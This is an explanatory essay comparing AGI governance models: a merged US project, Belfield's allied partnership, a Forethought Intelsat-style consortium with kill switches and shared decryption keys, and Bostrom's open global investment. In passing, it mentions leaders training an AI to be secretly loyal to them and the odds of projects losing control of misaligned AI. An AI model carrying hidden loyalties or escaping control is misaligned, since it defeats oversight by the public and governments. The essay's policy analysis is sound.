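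With no Western rivals to beat, a merged project would have less reason to skimp on safety. But good regulation could achieve some of this benefit without a merger. Competition also has safety benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. The case for merging therefore depends on how well governments can regulate several companies. By December 2026 the US had only a voluntary accord and some state laws, which strengthens the argument for a merger. However, a government that cannot regulate several companies may also run a single project badly.

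A merger would also affect the US lead over China. The larger that lead, the longer the US can pause when its AI becomes dangerous without being overtaken. Pooling compute would lengthen the lead, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would shorten it. Forethought left open which effect would be larger, but the compute figures allow a rough calculation.

Pooling the five leading developers' compute would immediately give the project the equivalent of about eleven months of OpenAI's recent compute growth. If compute accounts for half of AI progress, as AI 2027 assumes, pooling would save about five and a half months. If AGI is 24 months away at the companies' present pace, the merged project would need 18.5 months, so it would finish sooner only if bureaucracy slowed it by less than 23 per cent (1 − 18.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.23). Six months of merger negotiations would also cancel the gain.

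China could respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or even blockading Taiwan. A president who had justified the American merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

The effect on model theft is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and closer help from government agencies, but it would be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to protect models from less capable thieves than from China, which is more skilled and would have a stronger motive. The government could instead help several companies meet the same high security standard.

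Forethought disputes the view that rising costs make a single project inevitable, which some people give as a reason to plan for one. High costs would reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI costs $300 billion to train and brings in $700 billion, two companies can split the market and both make a profit.

### Power in a single project

Forethought argued against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. With no Western competitor, the project could keep its best AI to itself instead of selling it, and few outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. Its leaders might even train the AI to be secretly loyal to them. The project would also work so closely with the White House that neither could be relied on to restrain the other.

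*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes restraints that could be built into a US government project, without arguing that such a project should exist. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model. Separate teams would measure and manage the risks, and staff could object through a protected channel.

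These checks would work best while the project still depended on Congress for money and on its staff for research. Forethought asked what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had huge amounts of power, and said it had seen no convincing plan.

A sturdier safeguard is to ensure that other organisations also have powerful AI. Forethought suggests limiting a single project to basic training and safety tests, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. A similar rule could require a leading private company to sell its rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best. If computing power grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow twelvefold, and those rivals would be about eleven months behind. However, each extra copy of a model would give thieves another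 target.

Some critics worry more about the number of projects than about the power of one, because each extra project might build a misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend. If four independent projects each have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one will is 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴). The added risk would be smaller in practice, because real projects use similar methods and their failures would often coincide. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, accepts that separate developers may find it harder to maintain high safety standards.

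Forethought put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which helps explain why it worried more about tyranny. Someone who puts that risk at 50 per cent could reasonably accept a higher risk of tyranny in exchange for a project that can stop.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Allied governments could provide some of the restraint that a purely American project would lack. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a partnership between the US, its democratic allies and leading companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and ASML. The governments would probably borrow their share of the money, and technology companies and large investors would contribute in return for profits. The partners would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, train one model as a pilot, and expand only if the pilot went well.

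Belfield's closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the US and several allies. Allies that pay more get more of the technology, earlier access and a better chance of winning contracts. The programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.

Belfield expected a frontier cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, so much that even the richest companies would be "betting the company". The largest technology companies now spend that much in a year, so sharing the cost is a weaker reason for a partnership than it was. A better reason is that the allies have resources the project needs: the Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has the most advanced chip factories, and Canada and France have plentiful electricity. Together they could slow a US-only project by withholding these resources, although the East Asian allies depend on American military protection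 and would find it hard to resist pressure from Washington.

The partnership would need three other institutions around it:

- **Domestic regulation.** Companies would assess the risks before large training runs, protect their models from theft, open their data centres to auditors and pass independent tests before release.
- **An inspection agency.** Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would set common standards, check that members followed them and help spread the benefits.
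- **A non-proliferation treaty.** Members of this "Secure Chips Agreement" would not sell large quantities of advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's checks.

In the later stages, manufacturers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Private companies could then train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Belfield acknowledges that this might cut the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one, so the plan eventually raises the same worry about power as Forethought's single project.

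The scheme also relies on frontier AI needing scarce chips. Belfield accepts that much better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken the case for it. Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier would weaken it too.

### How the three kinds of project score

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties.

| Property | First | Second | Third |
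|---|---|---|---|
| Being widely accepted as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Preventing theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Showing that AI is safe before using it | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a race | Allied | Private | National |
| Avoiding conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Preventing misuse by those in charge | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

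Ranking the three projects from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on each of the seven properties gives totals of 16 for a private project, 16 for a national one and 10 for an allied one. These totals overstate the allied project's advantage. Some properties overlap, since a project that provokes an arms race also makes conflict more likely. Ranks also don't show whether the best option is much better than the next or only slightly better. Most importantly, feasibility should count for more than a seventh of the total, because a project that governments never set up cannot be safe, secure or legitimate.

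The top rank for preventing misuse depends on allies having real influence. Yet Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, because voting could cause gridlock or leave it outvoted. Allies could argue, and could leave if unhappy. Their threat to leave would be strong while the project needed their money and chips, but much weaker once it had AGI.

### Whether allies could agree in time

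Belfield concedes that building these institutions might take "years or decades", but AI could be speeding up its own development within two or three years. The transatlantic disputes that make RAND's coalition of democracies look unlikely would also slow the negotiations.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers a precedent for moving faster. Intelsat was a consortium of governments that financed and owned a global network of communications satellites. Congress passed the law behind it in 1962, the US and its allies signed interim agreements in 1964, and the first satellite was launched in 1965. The members did not begin negotiating the permanent rules until 1969, and those rules came into force in 1973.

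The US started with about 60 per cent of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. It got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later, and the permanent rules capped its share at 40 per cent. Even the quick agreement took about two years, although the US had a large technical lead and was ready to act alone. Governments negotiating an AGI project may have no more than two years.

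Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this precedent. The nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would have 52 per cent of the votes and decide most matters. Major decisions, including whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The other eight founders would together have 15 per cent of the votes, just enough to reach two-thirds when combined with the US share.

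The plan also protects the allies if the US breaks its commitments. Half the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it without the consent of six of them. Allies would therefore have a veto without having to leave, unlike in Belfield's partnership.

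Forethought's plan tentatively treats an international project as the best feasible option, and is more favourable to centralisation than Forethought's 2024 note. It also accepts that the US is more likely to agree to such terms if its leaders believe AGI is close. That would leave the least time to negotiate them.

### Bostrom's open global investment

Governments could avoid much of this negotiation by starting with existing companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed leaving AGI in private ownership and letting people, funds and governments anywhere in the world buy shares. His model allows for one leading company or several.

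A host government, probably the US, would supply the legal framework. It could block dangerous products, halt development until a company met safety standards, and insist on vetting staff. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, compares this with projects based on three precedents:

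- **The Manhattan Project** was a secret wartime programme that the US government funded and controlled. Bostrom objects that an AGI version would exclude nearly 96 per cent of the world's people and leave nobody outside the government with a veto.
- **CERN** is a European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of particle accelerators. An AGI version would need huge public funding, and its international staff would make theft harder to prevent.
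- **Intelsat** let governments invest in a shared business and earn a return. Bostrom thinks it comes closest to open investment, but a new treaty would take longer to arrange than a sale of shares.

If AGI is only a few years away, the main reason to prefer open investment is that it could be set up quickly. Company law, stock exchanges and property rights already exist, and the people who run AI companies have less reason to resist a plan that lets them keep their businesses. In *Open Global Investment*, Algon (2025) estimates that open investment would take months to set up, while each of the other three models would take years. Governments could then add treaties and stricter rules without stopping the work.

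Bostrom also trusts property law more than international promises. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that atomic cooperation would continue after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Bostrom notes that foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. These legal protections secure investors' money better than their influence, since a government that pays for a company can still take control of it.

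This model came closer in one respect in 2026, when Anthropic, which had been open only to private investors in 2025, prepared to sell shares to the public. But because the US limits foreign access to its best models, foreign shareholders could profit from an AI that their own countries may not be allowed to use. A government stake of the kind Trump has discussed would fit the model, although Bostrom regards a golden share with a veto as a form of soft nationalisation.

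### Shareholders without much say

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than a US national project. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own all of it, which gives a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom puts the coefficient for worldwide ownership of company shares at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal. But it is probably higher for the leading AI companies, because founders and early investors own much of them.

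Votes could be even more unequal than ownership. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share carries one vote and a founder's share can carry 1,000. If founders hold one share in every hundred and the public holds the other 99, the founders have 91 per cent of the votes (1,000 ÷ 1,099). Bostrom's numbers are only illustrations, and he would prefer votes to be widely spread. However, founders may refuse to sell shares to the public unless they can keep control.

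Wei Dai, who turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic, pointed out that a manager would have held such investors' votes. Dai also objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for work that made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answered that society should be wary of retroactively punishing people who followed the existing rules, and that governments could still tax extreme gains more heavily.

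Other readers thought the proposal offered too few safeguards against dangerous AI. Bostrom replied that both the company and the host government would have to approve a risky AI system, whereas in a Manhattan Project the government alone would decide. Requiring both approvals is an advantage, but Bostrom also wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they will oppose nationalisation. Those shares would weaken the safeguard by giving the leaders a reason to approve a profitable but risky system.

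### A dangerous capability in a finished model

Suppose developers finish training a model, and testers find that it can break into power grid control systems faster than engineers can repair them. It is also better at AI research than any other model, and a Chinese developer is three months behind. Someone must decide whether to delete the model, retrain it, release it with safeguards or keep it for internal research.

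In a single US project, Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would require the testers to alert the board, government leaders and the risk monitors through an emergency channel. Technical staff or leaders could order a pause, and the board would decide whether to give the model wider access to other systems. Without such a board, the president or an appointee would probably make that decision. With no Western rival, the project could spend most of its three-month lead on repairs, but nobody outside the government could force it to.

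In Belfield's partnership, the US government would make the decision after consulting its allies and the companies. Britain or Japan could block the model's release at home but could not stop Washington from using it. They could threaten to withdraw, but this would do more to delay the next model than to control the finished one. Under Forethought's version of Intelsat, any four of the nine founders could block deployment. The founders might then argue over whether using the model for the project's own research counted as deployment.

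Under open global investment, the company's board would first decide whether to release the model. The US government could forbid a release. If the board withheld the model, officials might demand a copy for their own cyber operations, and the company could resist in court, much as Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's sanctions. Shareholders might not find out until later, when they could try to replace the directors.

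If there were several companies, the government would also need to make the leading company's rivals wait. Otherwise, a rival could finish a similar model a month later, and the leading company would lose customers by being careful. A single company would have more time, but it would also be more powerful without competitors.

The company could also avoid the question of release by using the model only for its own research. The host government in Bostrom's proposal has the power to stop that too, but it would first have to know about the test results. Bostrom suggests, but does not require, that it place officials inside the company to find out.
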